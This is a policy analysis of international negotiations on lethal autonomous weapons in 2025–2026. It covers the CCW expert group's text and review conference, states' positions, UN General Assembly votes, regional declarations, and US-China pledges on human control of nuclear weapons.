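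If existing law already requires human control, that duty binds Russia and the United States whether or not they join a new treaty. Otherwise, only a new rule can create the duty, and it would probably bind only the states that accept it. Austria holds that the law already requires human control, but it wants a treaty because states would otherwise each interpret the law in their own way. Russia holds that existing law is sufficient and that human control helps ensure compliance with it, but also that each state should decide what form the control takes, so a government could set the standard it has to meet.

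### What the September text contains and what it lost

The group adopted its report by consensus late on 4 September, or early the next morning by some accounts, because the delegates had stopped the clock. A week later, In den Bosch presented it to the committee preparing the review conference and called the result "monumental", according to the UN's transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and confirms that humanitarian law applies to it. States agree that complying with the law requires control and human judgement, and that machines cannot take over accountability. The report also lists measures to reduce risks, such as mitigating bias.

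Even this agreement leaves room for interpretation. The December draft had "human judgement and control", but the delegates of the United States, Brazil and Singapore described the final wording as "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Italy's delegate said that people may exercise both "directly or indirectly". A government could therefore argue that limits built into the software count as control. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. It also said that "must" in the text reflects only obligations each state already has.

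Several provisions from earlier drafts did not survive.

| Provision in an earlier draft | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| A ban on using weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit | Brazil says the final text does not recognise it |
| A duty not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully | The chair deleted it on 3 September |
| Human approval before a system's mission or targets change significantly | Omitted, according to Norway |
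| Legal reviews after a system has been modified | Omitted, according to Ireland |
| References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Omitted, according to Human Rights Watch |
| References to ethics and to the design and development of weapons | Omitted, according to Human Rights Watch |

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. It adds that the final text narrows the relevant law from all international law to humanitarian law, leaving out human rights law. According to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, relaying The Guardian's reporting, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours proposing amendments and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had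 brought fundamental changes "at last minute".

Washington and Moscow may not have been responsible for every cut. In den Bosch told the delegates why he had deleted the paragraph on manufacture, according to another transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have, so he left the matter to future negotiations. Brazil's delegate said in the complaint that reliability, predictability and traceability had appeared in every earlier version, but the December draft does not mention them. Ireland's delegate traced them to the June 2026 version.

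The American objection had some merit. The United States said it wanted any legal rule stated in the text to be correct, and it pointed out that the participating states belong to different treaties. Türkiye, for instance, has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that contains many of the rules on attacks. But legal accuracy does not explain why the text no longer refers to traceability, since the group could have listed it as good practice without calling it law. Other states would find it harder to trust an army's account of a disputed strike without a record of how the weapon selected its target.

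The ICRC told the preparatory committee that the text mostly restates general rules and gives no specific guidance to the people who develop and use these weapons. Still, if Russia or the United States fielded a weapon that nobody controlled, critics in other governments could cite a document that both had accepted.

### Where nine governments stand

The preparatory committee's debate shows most of the main positions. The accounts of Pakistan's position and of some views on human control come from Bruun and colleagues. The entries on China draw on its 2022 working paper and on press reports from November.

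| State | New binding rules | Human control | Next step it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed; prefers voluntary guidelines | Helps armies comply, but is not a legal requirement | A mandate of several years |
| Russia | Sees no convincing case for them | Important, but each state decides how | More discussion |
| China | Reportedly open to a protocol | Humans should be able to halt the weapon | A mandate acceptable to all |
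| India | Cautious; does not want to stigmatise the technology | Has doubts about applying it at every stage | More deliberation, with enough time |
| Israel | Opposed | Has similar doubts to India | More discussion |
| Austria | In favour | Already implicit in the law | Immediate negotiations |
| Brazil | In favour | Central to obeying the law | Immediate negotiations |
| Pakistan | In favour of an instrument | Already implicit in the law | Negotiations |
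| South Africa | In favour of an instrument | | Negotiations, but only in the CCW |

These positions do not follow the usual alliances. Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules, though they disagreed on most other issues. The states calling for a new protocol included Austria, which is in the European Union, Pakistan, which is close to China, and Cuba, which is under a US embargo. Because binding rules have supporters in every camp, they are harder to dismiss as one camp's political manoeuvre.

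Military interest explains more of the opposition to binding law. The clearest opponents have advanced weapons industries and are fighting or preparing for wars in which autonomy would help them. Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, says that the group's work should not even serve as a step towards binding law. Pakistan is one exception. It has a large army and a rivalry with India, yet in 2013 it became the first country to call for a ban. It may expect to lose an arms race with its richer neighbour. If so, its support is more self-interested but just as useful to the campaign.

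These statements also express distrust of motive, though politely. India said that rules should not impede legitimate research and that states face different security conditions. A country still developing its technology has reason to worry that leading countries will write limits they can easily meet. Türkiye added the caveat that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. This reflects a different worry, that the rules could expose its technology. The caveat would also rule out one of the more direct ways of checking a weapon's software.

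### China's distinction and a munition that can be recalled

China's position is the hardest to classify. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper to the GGE, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but people always control it, can suspend it at any time, and can comply with humanitarian law when using it. The paper lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons, and its wording suggests that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable.

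A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, circles an area until it finds a target, and then dives into it. One might search a valley for tanks and attack the first it recognises, while an operator can call it back until the last few seconds.

| China's characteristic of an unacceptable weapon | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|
| It carries enough force to kill | Yes |
| No person intervenes or exercises control during the whole task | Arguably, if the operator only watches |
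| Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| It kills whatever the conditions or targets | No, it looks for tanks |
| It learns and extends its abilities beyond what people expect | No |

The munition therefore falls outside China's "unacceptable" category, and it probably counts as "acceptable" because the operator can recall it. If the enemy jams the radio link, nobody can stop the munition, so it is no longer acceptable. But it still does not kill indiscriminately or extend its own abilities, so it does not become unacceptable either. It then fits neither category, and this situation is common in war because of enemy jamming.

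The September text, by contrast, classifies the same munition as an autonomous weapon, whether or not anyone can recall it, because it selects its own targets within a class. It would be illegal only if nobody could use it in compliance with humanitarian law, which is unlikely for a munition that searches for and attacks tanks in an area without civilians. The ICRC's proposal would also allow it, within limits on time and place, but would ban a version that targeted people. Recall determines a weapon's status only under China's scheme. Under the other two, it is at most one way for an operator to keep control.

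China's proposed ban would cover almost no weapon that a competent army would want. A weapon that its own side cannot stop and that kills regardless of the target endangers the soldiers who launch it, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. The blinding laser protocol also banned only what armies can do without, but it outlawed a weapon that some countries had designed and might have deployed.

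In its September statement to the preparatory committee, China did not mention the distinction. It welcomed the report, supported further rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In November, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, another account based on The Guardian, China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. This might be an important opening, because it would separate China from Russia and the United States. China would also give up very little if the protocol used the 2022 definitions.

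### The review conference of November 2026

By the autumn, a majority of CCW parties supported negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour after the September session, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties. Halfway through the review conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign reported 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two figures measure different things, since some of the 76 had left the legal form open.

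Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating a treaty and finish within a year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also asked for a one-year mandate, arguing that the experts had already identified the elements a treaty needed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC had been calling since 2023 for a treaty by the end of 2026. The United States proposed five years of work on voluntary guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026).

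Russia stopped the conference from adopting its agenda on the opening day, 16 November. It demanded that observers, who include the European Union and campaign groups, speak only at the end of each session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Delegates continued in informal meetings. On the Thursday, Russia repeatedly asked for changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

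The informal meetings excluded some states that are not parties to the convention. On the last day, the delegation from Egypt, one of the excluded states, shouted at the conference president in protest. Russia's obstruction also prevented the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing protocols, including those on mines and blinding lasers. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had not acted in good faith but that the American delegates, who also opposed a binding treaty, had sought consensus.

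The parties reached a compromise before dawn on Saturday 21 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The GGE's mandate is therefore to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems over two years, ending in 2028. A News adds that the group is also to recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol; governments would then decide.

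The parties were already using the word "elaborate" in 2021, when they asked the group to elaborate "possible measures". Little came of that, but the task has since grown to the elements of an instrument in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a significant achievement, but also a glass half full or half empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

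There is some precedent for Nakamitsu's view. In December 2002 the CCW parties agreed to negotiate an instrument on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, without specifying that it would be binding. Within a year it became a binding protocol. Norway's delegate cited that process in September as a model. The present mandate is less promising, however, because the parties in 2002 were willing to use the word "negotiate" and no great power expected unexploded shells to help it win a war.

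France and Germany could matter a good deal over the next two years, but reports of their positions conflict. The accounts based on The Guardian say both preferred a voluntary agreement, as did Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Both reports may be partly right. The German foreign ministry said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but did not rule out a different mandate, according to Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. France told the preparatory committee much the same and in November promoted a mixture of binding and voluntary provisions. That could make a few prohibitions legally binding and leave the limits on other weapons voluntary, though Russia would still have to accept the prohibitions.

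### Staying in Geneva or leaving

If supporters of a treaty stay in the CCW, the states with the most advanced weapons remain part of the talks, but any one of them can weaken the text. Supporters could instead write a stronger treaty outside the CCW, as the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions did, but the most important states would probably not join it.

Several governments that want negotiations still oppose leaving the convention. South Africa warned that spreading the discussion over several forums would deepen divisions, and praised the convention for bringing together states with different interests and capabilities. Singapore argued that a premature treaty would not be the gold standard its supporters want, because it would hardly be effective without the states that develop and operate these weapons. India and South Korea warned against parallel sets of rules. South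 Africa, at least, was not simply making excuses for delay, since it asked for a negotiating mandate in the same speech as its warning.

The CCW's defenders can also cite the example of cluster munitions. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China were ready to accept a CCW protocol that would have restricted older models. About fifty states, many of them members of the stronger treaty made in Oslo, rejected it because they feared it would legitimise the newer ones. They protected the stricter norm, but the largest owners of the weapons remained free of any specific limit. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could lead to the same result if its members saw every weaker rule as a threat to it.

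Critics of the CCW reply that its inclusiveness has produced very little in more than a decade. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said states can agree on treaties in 15 months, and her colleague Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) argues that long mandates are meant to keep the issue away from the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. This is a campaign group's guess about motives, but it fits Russia's behaviour. Russia told the preparatory committee that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, obstructed the conference, and then let through a mandate that keeps the subject in the CCW for two more years.

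The convention also covers less than its defenders suggest. About a third of UN members have not joined it, and as Egypt's protest showed, they can be excluded from the talks. It covers weapons in war, so it does not address police forces that might use autonomous weapons against their own citizens. Bruun and colleagues report that many states welcomed discussing such matters in New York in 2025, where all UN members have diplomats and decisions do not require consensus. But most still considered the CCW the best forum for now.

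The CCW would also bind the great powers less than its defenders imply. A new protocol would apply only to the parties that consented to it, and it would take effect once twenty had done so. Russia or the United States could help write a protocol, weaken it and then not join, so their participation in the talks does not guarantee that they will accept the rule. A state might still block a protocol it could ignore, probably because it expects other governments to judge its weapons by the protocol anyway and does not want to have approved the text.

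Panama suggested a way to negotiate under the convention without waiting for consensus on a mandate. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol, and 70 of the 128 parties favour negotiations. The conference would then have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus. A majority could therefore start negotiations over Russia's objection but might not be able to adopt a protocol.

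The remaining option is a treaty negotiated in the General Assembly or by a group of willing states. It could contain the prohibitions the ICRC wants, which negotiators removed in September to reach consensus. It would be most useful against simple weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, said autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminals and armed groups. A treaty could oblige its members to control exports and punish people who build such weapons on their territory. But China makes most of the world's small drones and many of their parts, and Türkiye sells armed drones to dozens of countries. If both stayed outside the treaty, the trade could continue largely as before.

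Supporters of a separate treaty may gain more from threatening to negotiate one than from negotiating it. Russia, India and the United States all want to keep the subject in the CCW, so they have some reason to make small concessions if they believe the other states are about to leave. The threat is not very credible now. South Africa has spoken against leaving, Brazil still calls the CCW the best path, and none of the seven states behind the one-year proposal has offered to host negotiations elsewhere, as Canada and Norway did for the earlier treaties. Unless one of the seven does so before 2028, the states that want only voluntary guidelines can expect the majority to accept another extension.

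## General Assembly votes and regional declarations

Russia could hold up the Geneva conference, but no single state can block a decision in the UN General Assembly. Its members have voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. They also voted on a resolution about military AI in general in 2024 and 2025. These votes record the positions of nearly every government, including those outside the CCW.

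### How states voted

A difference of a few votes between one year and the next means little, because members vote on each draft twice and some delegations miss one of the votes. The first vote is in a committee of all members and the second is in the plenary, usually in December. In 2024, support for the autonomous weapons text rose from 161 votes in committee to 166 in the plenary because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added theirs, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The year before, the total had fallen from 164 in committee to 152 in the plenary, which voted three days before Christmas.

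Most of the names in the table come from three UN summaries: *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* for 2023, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* for 2024 and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for 2025. The 2024 plenary total is from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), and the 2026 result on autonomous weapons is from an AFP report in The Times of Israel, *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*. The last column includes abstentions in the total, so the share for the 2025 autonomous weapons text is 164 ÷ (164 + 6 + 7), or 92.7 per cent.

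| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | 164 | 5: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | 8: China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 92.7% |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 (plenary) | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15 | 90.2% |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 (plenary) | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | 92.7% |
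| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 | 5: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 9, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia | 92.1% |
| Military AI, 2024 (committee) | 165 | 2: North Korea, Russia | 6: Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria | 95.4% |
| Military AI, 2025 (plenary) | 167 | 5: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 5: Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia | 94.4% |
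| Russia's text on civilian AI, November 2026 (committee) | 79 | 57, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland | 42 | 44.4% |

Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos": ONU* dates the 2026 vote on autonomous weapons to 29 October. The committee usually votes then, so this is probably the committee vote, and the plenary total may differ slightly.

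Support for the autonomous weapons texts has barely changed in four years, but the states opposing them have. India, Mali and Niger voted against the first resolution, but by 2025 none of them opposed or abstained. The United States voted for the first resolution and Israel abstained, but by 2025 both were voting against. China abstained on the autonomous weapons texts in 2023, 2025 and 2026. It neither opposed nor abstained on the two military AI texts, perhaps because they say less about particular weapons.

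### A Russian resolution for comparison

The opponents of the 2025 texts included the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea, a group that does not resemble any alliance. When votes follow political alignment, most Western governments vote together and about fifty states oppose the text. Russia's annual text on not being the first to place weapons in space drew 52 votes against it in 2025, and a text championed by China on access to technology for peaceful purposes drew 53 in 2024. Only three to six states have opposed the autonomous weapons resolutions.

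Russia's resolution on civilian AI, which concerned the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, drew support from the same kind of bloc. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the text opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for broader access for developing countries, and explicitly excludes military uses. The Russian news agency TASS reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it and that its supporters included Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar. The plenary was due to vote in December.

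The committee approved Russia's text with 44 per cent of the votes, counting abstentions. (One report gives 47 abstentions instead of 42, which would make it 43 per cent.) The Assembly ignores abstentions when it decides whether a text has passed, and without them the share was 58 per cent. Every text in the table on autonomous weapons or military AI won more than 96 per cent, also excluding abstentions.

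Many states that supported Russia's text, and many that opposed it, also support a rule on autonomous weapons. At most 30 of the 193 members did not support the autonomous weapons resolution in October 2026. At least 49 of the 79 states that backed Russia's text a month later must therefore have voted for that resolution, as must at least 27 of the 57 that opposed Russia's text.

The comparison has limits, because Western governments had objections besides the sponsor, and some might have rejected the same text whoever proposed it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it would influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.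 Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part in the dialogue.

But Western governments have accepted similar aims from a rival before. In July 2024, 140 countries backed a Chinese resolution that also called for wider access to AI for developing countries, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The invasion of Ukraine makes it harder for Western governments to support a resolution from Russia than one from China, and Russia's co-sponsors did not broaden its resolution's appeal.

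The sponsors of the weapons texts were more varied. Austria introduced the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons with 30 co-sponsors, including Belgium, Cuba, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Switzerland and Venezuela, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the military AI texts. Both are American allies, but they drafted the texts with Egypt and other states from several regions. A government that distrusts Washington could vote for any of these texts without appearing to follow Washington's lead.

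Alignment still explains some votes. Belarus and North Korea have usually sided with Russia, and Mali and Niger, whose military governments were moving closer to Moscow, did so in 2023. But alignment cannot explain why the United States and Russia vote the same way, or why Poland and Türkiye, both NATO members, abstained in 2025 while most of their allies voted in favour. The military interests that divide states in Geneva explain these votes better.

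### Why the United States changed its vote

The United States voted for the military AI resolution in 2024 and against its successor a year later. Its delegate said the new text risked creating "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. According to an automatic transcript of the committee's meeting, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the delegate said the Trump administration would reject any UN effort to control AI as a violation of national sovereignty that would stifle innovation. The delegate also objected to the text's references to human rights law.

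The resolution's main new element was an informal three-day meeting in Geneva, open to every state, after which UN staff would write a factual summary. The UN secretariat estimated the additional cost at $77,600. This was far from centralised control, so the American objection was evidently to where the meeting might lead. The Dutch delegate had said that the sponsors did not presume a fixed endpoint. He or she probably meant to reassure governments that wanted to go slowly, but a government that fears a gradual slide into regulation could take the statement as a warning.

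The change of president explains the American reversal better than the change in the text. Klare links the vote to President Trump's call for the United States to win a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence", and to technology executives' complaints that even mild international controls would hold them back. The delegate said that Washington welcomed discussion of military AI outside the UN, but three months later the United States declined to endorse the REAIM text in A Coruña, which involved no UN control.

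The United States also changed its vote on autonomous weapons, and the choice of forum cannot explain the change. In 2023 it supported the first resolution but warned against any parallel process that would undermine the expert group in Geneva. It voted against the 2025 resolution even though that resolution set up no parallel process and asked the CCW's parties to finish their work in Geneva.

Russia opposed the military AI text for nearly the opposite reason. Its delegate said the text promoted an exclusively Western approach, built on a concept of "responsible use" that is not in humanitarian law and that states have not agreed on. He also said it exaggerated the risks of AI, which in Russia's view can make weapons more effective and reduce errors. The charge of a Western approach has some basis, since the phrase "responsible use" comes from the REAIM summits and the American declaration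 of 2023. But the United States also voted against the text, which makes it harder to describe as a Western instrument.

### Fears of monopoly and technology denial

Other governments share part of Russia's suspicion. Iran told the committee in 2025 that a few countries must not monopolise new technologies and that every state has a right to develop and use them. It called the idea of responsible application ambiguous and thought the idea reflected a selective, restrictive tendency. Iran therefore voted against several paragraphs and abstained on the resolution as a whole.

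Such statements come out of a long dispute over export controls. In the 2024 debate, Pakistan's delegate said that developing countries face "considerable obstacles" when they seek technology for peaceful purposes, and that exceptions made for political reasons had discredited the control regimes. China responded to the argument that export controls affect less than 1 per cent of world trade by saying that this share can include the most advanced equipment and that developing countries receive most of the refusals. Cuba said that the restrictions broke promises of cooperation in existing treaties, including those on nuclear and biological weapons.

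None of these three complaints was about the military AI resolution itself, but a rule on AI could add to them. Suppose states agreed to keep dangerous military AI away from irresponsible users. A government that exports advanced chips could then cite the rule when it refused a licence, and would decide for itself who was irresponsible. The buyer might lose chips it wanted for hospitals because they could also run targeting software. A country that distrusted the exporter's motives would therefore also have reason to distrust it as a supplier.

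American statements have not helped. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States was well ahead of China and every other country in AI and meant to stay there, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). At a Security Council meeting the same month, the United States opposed global governance of AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied that this position would help some major powers try to keep their superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony". China has its own reasons to say this, since American export controls are aimed largely at it. But the complaint should still worry supporters of a rule, because if the leading state refuses to be bound, any restriction that others accept would widen its lead.

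Some distrustful states respond by asking for stricter rules. Mexico objected to the term "responsible use" almost as strongly as Iran did, because member states had never agreed what it meant and the sponsors seemed to have decided its meaning in advance. It also pointed to the imbalance between countries whose armies already use AI and those whose armies do not. Mexico still voted for the resolution, but regretted that it did not clearly refer to significant human control. Egypt, which helped develop the text, also wanted stronger language on human control and thought the draft gave too much weight to the opportunities of military AI.

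Sponsors therefore cannot satisfy every suspicious government with the same change. Removing the word "responsible" might please both Iran and Mexico. Adding a firm requirement for human control would please Mexico and Egypt but give India, Israel and Russia a new reason to object. Offers of help are less divisive. The 2024 text called on states to share knowledge with developing countries, but only voluntarily, which does little for a country that mainly worries others will refuse to sell it the hardware.

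India voted for the 2025 military AI resolution but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict. The United States gave the same legal objection as one of its reasons for voting against the whole resolution. Governments with similar objections can vote differently, depending on whether they want the discussion to continue.

### Regional declarations

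Developing countries have issued their own calls for a treaty. On 23 and 24 February 2023, a week after the first REAIM summit, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Belén, Costa Rica. More than 30 countries endorsed the resulting Belén Communiqué, according to SGI's *Adoption of UN resolution marks a historic milestone toward new international law*. The communiqué called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument based on the two-tier approach.

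The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) followed in September 2023, when 15 states endorsed a declaration on autonomous weapons at a conference in Trinidad and Tobago. In April 2024, members of the West African bloc ECOWAS adopted a communiqué in Freetown, Sierra Leone, that also called for binding law. Costa Rica, Sierra Leone, and Trinidad and Tobago, which hosted the three meetings, co-sponsored the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons.

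These declarations matter mainly for distrust of motive, because nobody can plausibly accuse Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, or Sierra Leone of proposing a ban to protect a lead in military AI. However, campaigners had a large part in the meetings. Stop Killer Robots and SGI, a Buddhist organisation that campaigns for disarmament, helped organise the CARICOM conference, and both have an interest in presenting the declarations as milestones. They organised it with Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general's office and CARICOM's crime and security agency. The agency's involvement suggests a local concern, since Caribbean governments have more reason to fear armed drones used by gangs than by a neighbouring army.

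The main demand is much the same in all three declarations and close to what the ICRC wants, although Acharya's idea of localization suggests that each region would rework the proposal to suit its own beliefs. This similarity makes the declarations easier to combine in a single treaty, but it may also mean that governments adopted a campaign's language before working out what it would require of their own armed forces and police.

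The declarations have not fully united their regions. Argentina and Nicaragua abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in 2025. Mali and Niger stopped voting against it some time after the Freetown meeting, but they had already announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, so the communiqué may not have influenced their votes. African support has widened since then. In September 2026 Algeria called for binding rules on behalf of the continent's governments, Excélsior reports.

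States in a region could also go further without waiting for the rest of the world. Latin American states banned nuclear weapons from their territory in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, and the five recognised nuclear powers later joined a protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them. A regional treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly bind local armies and police. Outside powers would probably be slower to promise anything, because autonomous drones are cheap, useful in small wars and easy to move across a border.

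### What a yes vote costs

Sceptics can fairly object that a government gives up almost nothing by voting for a resolution without obligations, since it can still buy any weapon it likes. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" and asked the CCW's parties to complete a set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, was disappointed that the resolution did not require another round of consultations.

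Support shrinks as the commitment grows. In 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution that set up talks in New York, and 96 attended them the following May. By September 2026, just over 70 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva group's text, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to the campaign. That was up from 42 a year earlier, but still fewer than half of the 163 that voted for the resolution the next month. Some of the others may want a treaty but prefer to negotiate it elsewhere. Britain, Japan and South Korea did not oppose the 2025 resolution or abstain on it, yet in Geneva in November 2026 they reportedly preferred a voluntary agreement.

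The treaty banning nuclear weapons shows a similar gap. In 2025, 119 states voted for the resolution supporting the treaty, but only 74 had joined it, and none of those has nuclear weapons.

Still, governments vote as if the resolutions matter. They held more than a dozen separate votes on individual paragraphs of the 2025 military AI text, and Mexico said it abstained on some of them because the wording could shape later discussions. China has kept abstaining, although it says it favours a binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when conditions have matured" and a yes vote would hardly contradict that policy. It would not need this position, which the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls a "carefully cultivated ambiguity", if the vote carried no weight.

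States also seem to adjust their votes when their policies change. Abstentions on the annual resolution supporting the landmine treaty rose from 14 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, probably because the five states then leaving the treaty abstained after previously voting in favour. A yes vote is therefore weak evidence that a state would accept a binding rule, but a switch from yes to no, like the American one, is much stronger evidence that it would not. States would find it harder to vote yes without consequence if a resolution opened treaty negotiations in the General Assembly, where a majority could start them over the objections of Russia and the United States.

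## US-China statements on human control of nuclear weapons and major operations

Governments that reject one another's texts on autonomous weapons have made similar promises about nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all said in some form that people must stay in control of nuclear weapons, even if AI helps their armed forces detect an attack or plan a response. These are political commitments, and their wording differs enough that the same warning system could be consistent with one and violate another.

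### From a pledge by three allies to a sentence by two rivals

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. "Informing" extends the promise to the warnings and intelligence that reach a leader before the decision, and "executing" extends it to the steps between the order and the launch.

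At a briefing on 2 May 2024, the State Department official Paul Dean said the United States would welcome statements similar to its own from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. Dean called the principle "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior", according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*.

China did not adopt the allies' 2022 pledge, but on 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This shorter statement covers only the decision itself, whereas the 2022 pledge also covers what informs it, such as an AI system's warning to a president that an attack is under way.

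The Seoul REAIM text used the allies' longer wording, which may be one reason China had declined to endorse it two months earlier.

Other governments have since added versions of their own.

| Statement | What people must control |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
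| China, white paper of November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems, with people taking "ultimate responsibility" |
| Russia, report to the 2026 NPT conference | Unspecified; human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" |
| United States, report to the same conference | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
| India, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

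Pakistan supports human control over these decisions and has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. Israel and North Korea do not appear on the Arms Control Association's list.

Russia's position is the hardest to interpret. In a comment on the UN's 2024 resolution on military AI, it called human control "an important constraint" on AI weapons but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. It took the same position in Geneva. A "decisive role" for people could mean that the president alone orders a launch, or only that officers designed and supervise the system that orders it.

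The American pledge has survived a change of president, unlike the political declaration on military AI, which the State Department stopped promoting. The Trump administration joined Britain and France in restating the pledge in October 2025 and promised in its 2026 report to keep a person "in the loop" in all cases. Congress has also endorsed the principle, though its version requires "positive human actions" only when carrying out the president's decisions.

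### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

AI came up at three meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi in 2026. During Trump's state visit to China in May, they agreed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, which Beijing confirmed the following week, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). In September, Xi told an audience at the White House that AI must stay "always under human control". Trump had just written on social media that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). But his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other, and that they had agreed to meet again.

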